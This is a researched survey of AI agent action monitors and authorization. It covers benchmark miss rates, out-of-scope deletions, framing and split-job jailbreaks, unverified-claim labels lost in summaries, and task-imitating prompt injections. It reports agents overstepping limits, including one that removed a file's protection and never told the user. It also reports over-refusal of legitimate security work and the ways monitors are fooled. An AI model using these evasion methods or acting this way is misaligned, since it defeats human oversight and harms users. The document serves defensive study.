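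Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page lists seven older models, which agreed with the human majority in 78% to 89% of cases. Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches in the safe contexts, especially among commercial models, which sometimes refused questions that people thought they should answer. These were questions to a chatbot, so the percentages don't carry over to an agent's actions. Participants also judged each context as described, so their answers show how much a true context should matter, but not how much weight a monitor should give to a user's unverified claims about themselves.

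Some models keep their original verdict even after reading the context. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as judges of whether requests were safe. When a request contained slang too recent for the models to know, explaining the slang improved their F1 score, which combines missed and false flags, by an average of 10%. Unrelated explanations had little effect. But when the researchers changed the definition of unsafe, the judges mostly kept applying the standard they had learned in training.

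A judge like that can act much like a fixed rule even when its developer intends it to judge actions against the task. The two perfect scores on AuthorizationPairs show that judges can avoid this. Models probably have weaker preconceptions about whether a particular refund is authorized than about topics such as violence or drugs, so evidence about the refund can more easily change the verdict.

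## When the request does not state its limits

Two monitors made no mistakes on AuthorizationPairs, but Jing and colleagues had included the policy and evidence needed to decide each case in that case's context. Real requests often leave such details out. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to delete the stale artifacts (files left behind by experiments, such as saved copies of a model) for a range of tickets (numbered items of work). Several people have artifacts under those numbers, and the user hasn't said whose to delete. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's.

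The deletion fits the request as written, and nobody has lied or planted an instruction. But whether the user authorized it depends on a limit they had in mind and didn't state.

### Most out-of-scope actions passed

The example comes from the November 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who tested the monitors in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each agent worked through 128 tasks that involved canceling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services, or deleting artifacts or code branches. An action counts as out of scope if it targets an object that the benchmark's answer doesn't permit.

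| Agent | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The monitors barely distinguished out-of-scope actions from authorized ones. Codex's monitor blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the authorized ones, and Qwen Code's blocked 20% and 31%. Claude Code's did slightly better, blocking 46% and 37%, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

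When the request named its target, Claude Code and Codex never went out of scope, and Qwen Code did in 3% of requests. When the request gave only a range of tickets and didn't say "my", Claude Code and Qwen Code each proposed out-of-scope actions in 31% of requests, and Codex did in 75%.

Using a stronger model did not reliably improve the monitors. With a stronger model from the same company, Codex's monitor missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions instead of 77, and Qwen Code's missed 26 of 35 instead of 25. Claude Code's misses fell only because the stronger model refused to answer. When Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same actions under a common procedure, the miss rates ranged from 29% to 87%. The setting that best separated the two kinds of action still missed 29% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 30% of the authorized ones.

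More information about the objects didn't reliably help either. When the researchers added tool outputs and facts such as each object's owner and status, the overall miss rate went from 58% to 59%, while false blocks fell from 25% to 16%. The effect on misses varied by model. Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

The main reason is that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. A monitor may have a record that an artifact belongs to Sam, but it can't determine that deleting the artifact is out of scope unless it is also told that the user wanted only her own artifacts deleted.

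A monitor could block whatever the user hasn't clearly authorized, which is roughly what Anthropic tells its classifier to do. Applied consistently, this standard would block both deletions, because the request didn't specify the user's own artifacts either. The monitor would then have fewer misses but more false blocks.

### Adding one sentence of scope

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating its scope. For the artifact task, the sentence permitted deleting only artifacts in the development environment that belonged to a user called Alex and to a particular software component. It did not list the artifacts. The monitors then judged the same recorded actions again.

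| Monitor | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ from those in the first table because the monitors don't always give the same verdict on the same action. Over three rounds, Claude Code's monitor missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. The range for Codex covers two runs, and the drop in false blocks for Codex could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

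Making a monitor stricter usually reduces misses but increases false blocks. Here misses and false blocks both fell, because a monitor given the limit can block the deletion of Sam's artifacts and allow the deletion of Alex's.

Some of the remaining misses occurred because the monitor couldn't identify the target. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool output, which the monitors in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't read. In the common procedure, stating the scope without providing tool outputs didn't lower the miss rate for job cancellations, which was 60%, compared with 55% under the original requests. Adding the outputs reduced it to 4%. Withholding tool outputs protects a monitor from planted text, but it can also prevent the monitor from applying a limit the user has stated.

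Codex's monitor, which rates an action's authorization and risk separately, made a different kind of mistake. In the second run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. Of those, it blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk but allowed 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. Its explanations for 15 of those 16 described the action as reversible, limited or small. Allowing a low-harm action can be reasonable when authorization is uncertain, but a user who has stated a limit probably expects it to hold for small actions too.

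The sentences were also better than most users would write. Yang and colleagues based them on the benchmark's answers, which made the sentences complete and correct, and didn't test partial or mistaken ones. They contrast their results with those of *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which clarified only the terms for the environment. In that study, agents still acted on wrong targets in 40% to 49% of the runs that changed anything.

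### Actions the monitor never judged

The 128 tasks come from AmPermBench, a benchmark that Ji and colleagues published in April 2026 to test Claude Code's auto mode. The requests vary in how explicit the instruction is, how many objects it could cover, and whether those objects are in a low-impact or high-impact environment. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions the researchers labeled unauthorized (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 they labeled authorized (19.8%).

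Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. Auto mode allows such edits without review, since developers can usually inspect and undo them. But in this test, the record of stored artifacts was a project file, and the agent often edited it when it couldn't find the usual command for deleting an artifact. Auto mode allowed all 93 edits, including 51 that the researchers labeled unauthorized.

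The agent used the most convenient tool available and wasn't trying to evade the monitor, which didn't cover actions taken that way. Months later, in experiments with Claude Code for *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026), file operations that the product already allows inside the working directory were still exempt from the classifier.

The 81.0% figure probably overstates how often auto mode let the agent change the wrong object. Ji and colleagues counted some deletions of the correct artifact as unauthorized because the agent had edited the record instead of using the storage command. Yang and colleagues, whose labels depend only on the object, would count these deletions as authorized. Artifact tasks account for 78 of the 115 misses. In the other three kinds of task, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unauthorized actions, or 64%.

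The requests also told the agent to act without asking a follow-up question if it had enough information. Without that instruction, it might have asked about the limits more often.

Higher stakes made the monitor stricter but not much better at telling authorized actions from unauthorized ones. From the low-impact to the high-impact environments, misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but false blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier relies on signs of risk, such as an action that affects many objects at once, and doesn't verify that the user authorized each object. If so, judging actions against a task whose scope isn't specified works much like a fixed rule against operations that look dangerous.

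### Why Anthropic's miss rate is lower

In Anthropic's own test, Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of overreaching actions. The three tests of the classifier include different actions and define "unauthorized" differently.

| Test | Unauthorized actions judged | Basis for the label | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 | Someone refused or flagged the action | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 91 | Benchmark's answer, sometimes including the method used | 70.3% |
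| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | 24 | Benchmark's set of permitted objects | 54% |

Anthropic's cases came from real work, and each was noticeable enough for someone to object. An unrequested force push, for example, is dangerous whoever owns the branch. AmPermBench's cases were designed to be hard to judge. For example, deleting Sam's artifact looks the same as deleting Alex's, except for the name.

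The rate of false blocks also depends on which cases are tested. Anthropic measured its 0.4% rate on real tool calls, most of which were probably routine. In AmPermBench, the authorized actions are deletions, cancellations and restarts, which a cautious monitor is more likely to block.

The samples are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Thirteen misses out of 24 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 72%, which doesn't overlap the interval for Anthropic's figure, 9% to 30%. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater, because several actions can come from the same task and the monitor's verdicts vary. The tests also used different versions of the product.

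So neither figure is a general error rate for Claude Code. Anthropic's figure is more relevant to overreach that a user would notice, and the benchmark results to loosely worded requests in a shared workspace. The same caution applies to comparing Codex's 93% with the recall OpenAI reports from its own tests.

### How agents respond to missing limits

A monitor matters less if the agent stays within the user's limits by itself, and adding a sentence that stated the scope helped the agents even more than it helped their monitors. When Yang and colleagues had the three agents repeat all 128 tasks with this sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Under the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to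 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with AmPermBench, examined this behavior on a larger set of tasks. It gave each of five combinations of agent and model 2,208 requests. The agent changed the wrong object or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where it acted.

The main cause was an unclear target. When the request identified a unique object, 67.9% of the runs where the agent acted ended with the right change and nothing more. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", that share fell to 8.6%. Vagueness about the intended action mattered less, reducing the share from 50.9% to 29.4%. The potential damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of low-impact cases and 64.0% of high-impact ones.

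An agent can also ask what the user meant. The five combinations of model and software did so in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. The software seemed to matter, since one model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, another coding agent. The researchers suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured overreach with no monitor in place, using a benchmark generator called Overeager-Gen. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files and the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agents tested deleted the passwords.

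The researchers isolated the effect of stating limits by writing 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except for a passage describing what the user consents to. Removing the passage raised the rate of overreach from 0% to 17.1% for Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Qu and colleagues selected the 76 scenarios by hand, and one rate fell from 21.1% to 6.6% when they repeated the test with a different random seed. In a set of 500 scenarios where other features also varied, the gap between GLM-4.6's rates with no stated limit and with an explicit one shrank to 2.6 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce.

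Qu and colleagues consider the consent passage a flaw in a benchmark because the agent no longer has to work out the limits itself. The passage is an advantage for someone who only wants the agent to stay within bounds.

A follow-up, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found overreach in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on harmless requests. This figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary tasks go wrong, because SNARE directs more runs to the kinds of scenario that most often cause overreach and adds small nudges toward it.

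SNARE's comparisons between agents need similar caution. Overreach rates ranged from 4.8% to 57.2% across 20 combinations of agent and model. The agent software explained 56% of the variation, and the model explained 21%. But OpenHands, which overreached least in the earlier benchmark (0.2% to 4.5%), had the highest rate in SNARE when paired with another model. The software matters, but the two studies don't show which software is safest.

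An agent can break a limit even when it is stated. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an agent that found a read-only file in a project whose instructions listed protected files. The agent removed the protection, edited the file and never told the user. Agents can also contribute to breaches when a person supervises them. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues gave 40 people the same authorized scope for a security test, and those working with an AI agent went outside it much more often than those working alone.

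### Who writes the limit, and when

The sentence that permits the agent to delete only Alex's artifacts is itself a rule. In simplified code, with "auth" as the component's name, it could read:

```
permit delete(artifact)
when artifact.environment == "development"
  && artifact.owner == "alex"
  && artifact.component == "auth"
```

The same conditions are part of the task if the user attaches them to a single request, and a fixed rule if an administrator applies them to all of Alex's sessions. The two kinds of check therefore differ partly in who writes the limit and when.

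| Who sets the limit | When | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator or developer, in a fixed rule | Before the task exists | The limit doesn't suit the task |
| The user, in a scope statement | With the request | The user forgets a condition |
| A model, in a derived policy | After the request, before the agent starts | The model guesses the missing condition |
| The monitor, in its verdict | When the agent proposes an action | The monitor guesses the missing condition |

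Deriving a policy from the request doesn't solve the problem in the artifact example. The model writes the policy from the same incomplete sentence, so the policy includes a guess about whose artifacts the user meant, and code then enforces that guess for the rest of the task.

Yang and colleagues needed only eight sentences to state the missing limits for all 128 tasks in AmPermBench. Together with the original requests, those sentences gave the correct label for all 389 combinations of request and object that came up. An organization could probably write many such limits once, for instance that an agent may delete only objects belonging to the person it works for. Code with access to ownership records could then enforce them more consistently than the monitors that still missed 8% to 26% of out-of-scope actions. Real work would need more than eight rules because it is more varied than the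 benchmark's four families of tasks.

Some limits change with the task. If Sam has left the company and Alex has the job of clearing out his files, a standing rule against deleting other people's artifacts would block the work she asked the agent to do. Someone has to state the exception, and a monitor can't apply it without reading the request.

The agent could also ask Alex whose artifacts she means. Her answer would supply the missing condition. Users may reflexively click "yes" on ordinary permission prompts, but Alex couldn't answer this question that way. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the scope is unclear, but they didn't measure how often an agent would have to interrupt its work to ask.

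## False claims of purpose and permission

Alex has no reason to lie about whose artifacts she means, so asking her works. A thief who has taken over her session would say whatever gets the deletion approved. He might claim that Alex is clearing out Sam's files because Sam has left the company. If that were true, an honest Alex would need the monitor to accept the same exception.

A check against the stated task can't catch such a lie, because the deletion does serve that task, just as the thief's "refund" did. A liar can nearly always find a suitable story. Siu and colleagues found an innocent setting for each of 45 attack tasks, and a dishonest user could claim to be in any of them. Requiring more specific wording doesn't help much either. Claude Code's monitor requires the user to name both the force push and the branch, which a user who wants to destroy the branch will willingly do.

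### Ways to frame a harmful request

A framing attack presents a harmful request as part of a legitimate purpose or role. The main types falsify or leave out different things, so different evidence could expose them.

| Framing | What the request falsifies or hides | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed profession or status | Who is asking | Proof of identity from outside the conversation |
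| Claimed authorization | Whether anyone approved the action | A record of the approval |
| Fiction or hypothetical | Whether the effects are real | The tool call |
| Routine work | What the action is for | The action's target and effect |
| Split job | The goal that the parts add up to | The parts taken together |

Early jailbreak research, mostly from 2023 and 2024, concerned chatbots, whose harmful output was text. Dangerous instructions are just as dangerous inside a story. An agent's payment also moves real money whatever story surrounds it, so fiction should be less likely to mislead a monitor that judges the tool call. Classifiers that read only the request are more vulnerable to it. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes one such classifier, reports in its error analysis that long, sophisticated narratives seemed to dilute the signs of harm, which let some harmful requests through.

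A model that behaves safely in a chat may not do so with tools. For *Same Intent, Different Actions*, Kim (2026) wrote 52 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, each in six Korean forms that differed in cues such as politeness and authority. Three Qwen3 models gave no unsafe responses without tools, but all three committed violations with them. The violation rate varied with the form and was highest for urgent requests.

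*Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of describing harmful requests as routine work. Across 114 scenarios, this raised compliance by 16 to 24 percentage points for models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, but made no clear difference for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the 30 main scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 8.9% of the openly harmful requests and 23.3% of the reworded ones.

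The models in that test were small and had no tools, and a language model judged whether they had complied. No person checked that every reworded request kept its harmful goal, so some of the extra compliance may have come from requests that the rewording had made harmless.

Liu and colleagues also told the models that a planning agent had already approved the task. Adding this claim to the same kind of plan raised compliance by 16 points for DeepSeek's model and 11 for Google's, barely changed it for OpenAI's and lowered it by 17 for Claude.

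Claims about identity also have mixed effects. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), five models all rejected a user's unsupported claim to be their developer. The user then asked to prove it by answering questions. Claude refused to test the user. ChatGPT asked questions but said the answers could only show what the user knew, not who the user was. Llama wrote a test, graded it and then accepted the claim. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents complied with unsafe requests more often when they had the lower status in a conversation.

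Some agents resist false claims of purpose. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), one refused to forge an email's sender address, although the person asking tried several times to present it as a harmless exercise. That case involved one agent and a handful of attempts.

### When a claim loses its "unverified" label

A request may pass through several agents before a monitor judges the action. For example, one agent plans, another summarizes the plan, and a third stores a shortened note. Along the way, the agents can keep a claim that someone authorized the action but drop the warning that nobody verified it. The claim may have started as a lie, a mistake or a guess.

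Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how much that loss matters. Hu wrote 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor temporary access to an analytics dashboard. Each would be acceptable if someone had verified the authorization, but otherwise a monitor should refuse it or refer it to a person. Eleven monitors judged every action under four conditions:

- The note made no claim about authorization.
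- The note attributed a claim of authorization to a planning agent and labeled it unverified.
- The note stated the same claim with no label or attribution.
- The note labeled the claim verified.

| Monitor | No claim | Labeled unverified | Bare claim | Labeled verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
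| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 50% | 88% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 65% | 88% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% |

For the first nine monitors, the percentages are the average probability the model assigned to approving the risky actions. For the last two, they are the share of sampled answers that approved them.

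Among the first nine models, Qwen2.5-14B changed the most. Its approval rate rose from 9% to 98% when the label and attribution were removed. But it approved 75% of the actions even when the note made no claim, so the bare claim added only about 22 points. Most of the rise came from removing the label, which had led the model to reject actions it would otherwise have approved.

The label had this effect on only four of the eleven monitors. The other seven approved more actions when given a claim labeled unverified than when given no claim. Qwen2.5-3B's approval rate rose from 4% with no claim to 99% with the labeled claim, almost as high as with a verified claim. For every monitor, the approval rate with the bare claim was within six percentage points of the rate with the verified claim.

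Hu removed the whole phrase that named the claim's source and called the claim unverified. A further test on three monitors varied the wording of that phrase. Qwen2.5-14B approved 16% of the actions when the note called the claim unverified, but 87% when the note said that the requester had reported the authorization without saying that it was unverified.

The effect was smaller on requests that other researchers had written. Hu added claims of a supervisor's approval to 754 harmful prompts from the WildGuard benchmark and 250 unsafe agent actions from ATBench. Across nine monitors, an unlabeled claim raised average approval from 15.6% to 29.8% on WildGuard and from 53.0% to 73.5% on ATBench. Many of the WildGuard prompts were plainly harmful, and permission doesn't make such a request acceptable. The claim also raised approval of ATBench's safe actions by about 15 points, so it partly made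 the monitors more lenient in general.

Ordinary processing often removed the warning, even without an attacker. In 60 summaries by five models, 10% to 13% lost it completely, and most of those came from the smallest model. Shortening notes for an agent's memory caused greater losses, from 36% to 90% depending on the model.

Hu then ran the full sequence. With the label intact, three monitors approved at most 5% of the risky actions but rejected 47% to 100% of 16 routine, safe requests. After a real summary and memory note, they approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions and rejected none of the safe ones. The label had made these monitors reject more requests of both kinds without helping them tell risky requests from safe ones.

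A better summarizer didn't solve the problem. It kept the wording about verification 98% of the time instead of 59%, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. Its summaries often stated the authorization as the main point and put the caveat at the end.

Telling monitors to reject any unverified authorization also had mixed results. The instruction removed the effect of losing the label for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but increased it for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many safe requests, even when the note marked the authorization as verified.

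Most of these monitors are small models from 2024, and Hu chose borderline actions on purpose, so the percentages don't predict how a current product would behave. The comparison between conditions is more useful, and suggests that a monitor's caution can depend on a few words that another model may delete. Hu recommends storing a claim's verification status separately from the text and attaching it to the claim, but didn't build such a system.

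### Refusals of honest professionals

Security workers have good reasons to ask about attacks, but models often refuse them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that students made to three models from 2024 while defending live systems in a US competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers as refusals. The rates were highest for some of the most important work, at 43.8% for securing systems and 34.3% for analyzing malware.

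The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorized or mentioned the competition, compared with 11.6% of other requests. The students may have mentioned authorization mainly when a request sounded dangerous, so Campbell and colleagues also rewrote requests to remove the claim, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The researchers appear to have rewritten only requests that a model had refused, so part of the drop may have come from asking a second time.

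The refusal rate reached 50% when a request combined such a claim with terms like "exploit" or "payload". Judging from the published percentages, that figure is based on only about ten requests.

The percentages also imply that about 130 requests, or 5.6%, mentioned authorization. If more than 5.6% of attackers claimed to be authorized, the claim would count as evidence that a student making it was an attacker. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreak attempts. A model that treats the claim as a warning sign could be wrong about every student in the competition, even if most people who make the claim are attackers. But honest users elsewhere may make the claim much more often, since the students all had permission and so had little reason to mention it.

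These refusals came from chatbots rather than an action monitor, and newer models may behave differently. The problem could be worse for an agent, because a person can reword a refused question, but an agent working alone may fail at the task. Some companies let security workers verify their identity in advance, so the model doesn't have to judge a typed claim.

### Attackers posing as security testers

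In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved major steps, such as using stolen passwords to reach other systems.

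The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Their software also divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Hired testers scan networks and try passwords too, so these actions fit the stated purpose. Anthropic says role-play was "the key" to getting Claude to take part. But because the operators also split up the work, the case doesn't show how much the false story alone influenced Claude.

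A fixed rule against scanning other organizations' systems would have stopped much of this, but it would also have stopped the work of every real tester. A narrower rule could allow scanning only when a system's owner has confirmed the test, but that confirmation would have to come from a source other than the person requesting the scan.

At the campaign's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic reports that this sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but some of the intrusions had already succeeded by then.

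Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) updates findings from November 2025, when Google described attackers who used similar pretexts, posing as security researchers or as students in hacking contests. In one case, its Gemini model declined to help an attacker find weaknesses in a system he had already broken into. Google reports that Gemini gave him useful information after he claimed to be taking part in a contest, and that he kept using the story for several weeks.

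Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the 2025 group's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One extortionist claimed to have collected genuine bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report security flaws, from two of the companies they had broken into. If so, this person could truthfully have claimed to be a security researcher paid by both companies, but even a true claim about someone's profession doesn't establish what they intend to do next.

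These reports show that attackers lie about their purpose, but not how often the lies succeed, because they cover only cases that the companies caught and chose to publish. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then extended its automated detection to signs of high-risk behavior. Behavior is harder to fake than a job title because an attacker must eventually carry out the attack.

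### Jobs split into innocent parts

A user can get an agent to do a harmful job without lying, by splitting it into separate requests. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) trace this idea to two studies of chatbots (Jones et al., 2024; Glukhov et al., 2025) and measure its effect on agents. They created 253 harmful jobs in a simulated workplace with databases, code repositories and file storage. They gave seven agents each job whole, and then as a series of about six separate requests.

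| Result | Whole job | Split job |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs refused, six agents | 88–96% | 6–17% |
| Jobs fully completed, six agents | 0–3% | 43–68% |
| Jobs refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% |
| Jobs fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16% | 32% |

A split job counted as refused if the agent declined any part of it. Most split jobs that failed did so because the agent made mistakes, not because it refused.

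Kothamasu and colleagues designed each part to be harmless in isolation. Three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, judged about 97% of the parts harmless, and the researchers mostly agreed when they checked a sample of 150. A monitor that sees only one part at a time has little evidence of harm, whether it applies a fixed rule or compares the action with that part's stated purpose.

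Showing a monitor more of the job helps, but some monitors benefit more than others. In *AgentHazard* (2026), guard models flagged at most 5% of harmful jobs when they saw only the first step. When they saw all the steps together, the best of them flagged 27%. Three sizes of one guard model performed almost identically, which suggests that the problem is what these models learned to look for, not their size.

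Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, got much better results with a general-purpose model. They used Google's Gemma 4 to rate how suspicious a conversation was and capped false alarms at 10% of harmless conversations. It caught 78% of split-up jobs when given only the agent's latest message and 96% when given the whole conversation. This is the clearest evidence that checking more of the conversation can expose a job whose individual steps look innocent.

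A 10% false alarm rate would be a problem in ordinary use, because if one conversation in 100 were harmful, only about 9% of the better monitor's flags would be correct. The test was also fairly easy. A language model wrote the agents' side of the conversations, and nobody adapted the attacks to evade the monitors.

Pramod and colleagues also scored the timing of the first flag, giving credit only if it fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the job. By this measure, the monitor that read the whole conversation succeeded in 17% of harmful cases, mainly because it flagged too early. When asked to read the same material but rate only the agent's actions, it succeeded in 43%, and the share of jobs it caught at any point barely fell, to 94%. An early flag can still prevent the harm, but it may also interrupt someone who has only taken steps an honest user might take.

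The monitors often reacted to a request even when the agent did nothing wrong. On most models, monitors that were supposed to rate the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused as soon as it reached the first harmful step.

Reading the whole conversation helps only if the attacker keeps the job in one conversation. Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the agent's history between parts to imitate an attacker who uses several accounts. A monitor confined to one account would then see only part of the job. Some fixed rules would still work, such as one that forbids any agent to alter audit records. About a quarter of the jobs in their paper involved tampering with such records, and some tool call has to make the change, however the attacker divides the instructions. The rule would block that call from any account. A rule like this wouldn't stop someone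 from compiling a file on a private person through several individually permitted searches, because the harm comes only from combining the results.

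## When someone other than the user writes the task

In all of these cases, the liar is the user or someone in control of the user's account. A monitor can also go wrong when the user is honest, if it mistakes someone else's text for the user's request. The user's own words remain a sound standard under prompt injection, but only if the monitor can distinguish them from other text.

### The confused deputy

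A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else. Norman Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler worked as designed, but it held authority from both the company and the user and had no way to separate the two.

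An agent that reads email and makes payments has the same problem. It can spend money from the user's bank account, and it reads text from anyone who can send an email. A monitor should catch a payment that an email told the agent to make, but it won't if it mistakes the email for the user's request.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) looked for this weakness in three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, each limits which tools an agent has, but none checks whether the values in a call, such as the recipient of a payment, are authorized. In a test with simulated payments, LangChain's default code carried out a call that switched a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. A coded check blocked the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list.

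Mellafe Zuvic requires that nothing on that list come from a model, even indirectly, because an injection that can change the call might otherwise change the list too. Derived policies don't meet this requirement because a model writes them.

### Injections that imitate the task

A crude injection tells the agent to drop the user's task and take an unauthorized action, while a more careful one presents the same action as necessary for the task. Mellafe Zuvic compared how often several models attempted the action under each kind of injection.

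| Model | Crude injection | Presented as part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 46% |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 32% | 52% |
| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 24% | 4% |

The rise for Latam-GPT in English could be due to chance. Its fall in Spanish probably isn't, although the model ran in a compressed form without its normal tool-calling format, which may have affected the result. The table contains selected results from a larger benchmark by the same researcher, so it doesn't show how large the effect is on average.

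A separate test of 27 models used only injections presented as part of the task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action 60.3% of the time, while the 15 flagship models did so 18.9% of the time. These are attempts in a sandbox, before any monitor has judged the call.

Other researchers found the same pattern. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), injections lightly tailored to the user's task succeeded 5.6 times as often as untailored ones on one test site and 2.5 times as often on another, though the sample was small.

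An attacker can also choose a goal that is close to the user's. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a banking agent to set up a recurring payment for the amount she usually pays for Spotify, 50. A conventional test injection tries to make the agent change her password, while one closer to her request tries to make it schedule a payment of 51.

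Gong and colleagues gave each of seven models three conventional injections per task and three whose goal was a slightly wrong version of the right answer. On text tasks such as answering questions, the share of tasks where at least one injection worked was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher for the second kind. For a model that Meta had trained to resist injection, the share was 3.2% with conventional injections and 36.7% with the second kind. The second kind also worked more often in agent tasks, for every model.

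Part of the difference may arise because the researchers tailored the closer injections to each task but drew the conventional ones at random from a fixed set. They had the correct answer to each task when they wrote the closer injections, and a real attacker may not have it.

The payment of 51 is also hard for a monitor to catch. A relevance check would flag the password change, but it would pass a payment of roughly the right size to the right recipient, because that serves the request. To detect that the amount is wrong, the monitor would need the user's past transactions, and the attacker planted the injection in one of them.

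### Project files and subagents

A monitor may be designed to treat some text as instructions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's classifier reads the same CLAUDE.md file as the agent, so a line such as "never force push" guides both. The file is often part of a shared project, so other contributors can edit it. An agent may be able to edit it too, and Claude Code loads it into a user message at the start of the next session. A permission added by a stranger could let an attack through, which is more serious than the inconvenience an added restriction would cause.

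Anthropic guards against the most direct version of this, in which a downloaded project comes with its own permissions. Users can write their own rules for the classifier, including exceptions to what it blocks, but Claude Code ignores any such rules in a project's settings files.

A similar problem arises when an agent delegates work to a subagent, a second agent that handles part of the job. Suppose a user says "clean up my branches", and the main agent tells a subagent to delete a list of branches on the remote server. Auto mode would normally block that deletion because the user never asked for it. But in the subagent's session, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. It names the action and the targets, so the deletion looks fully authorized.

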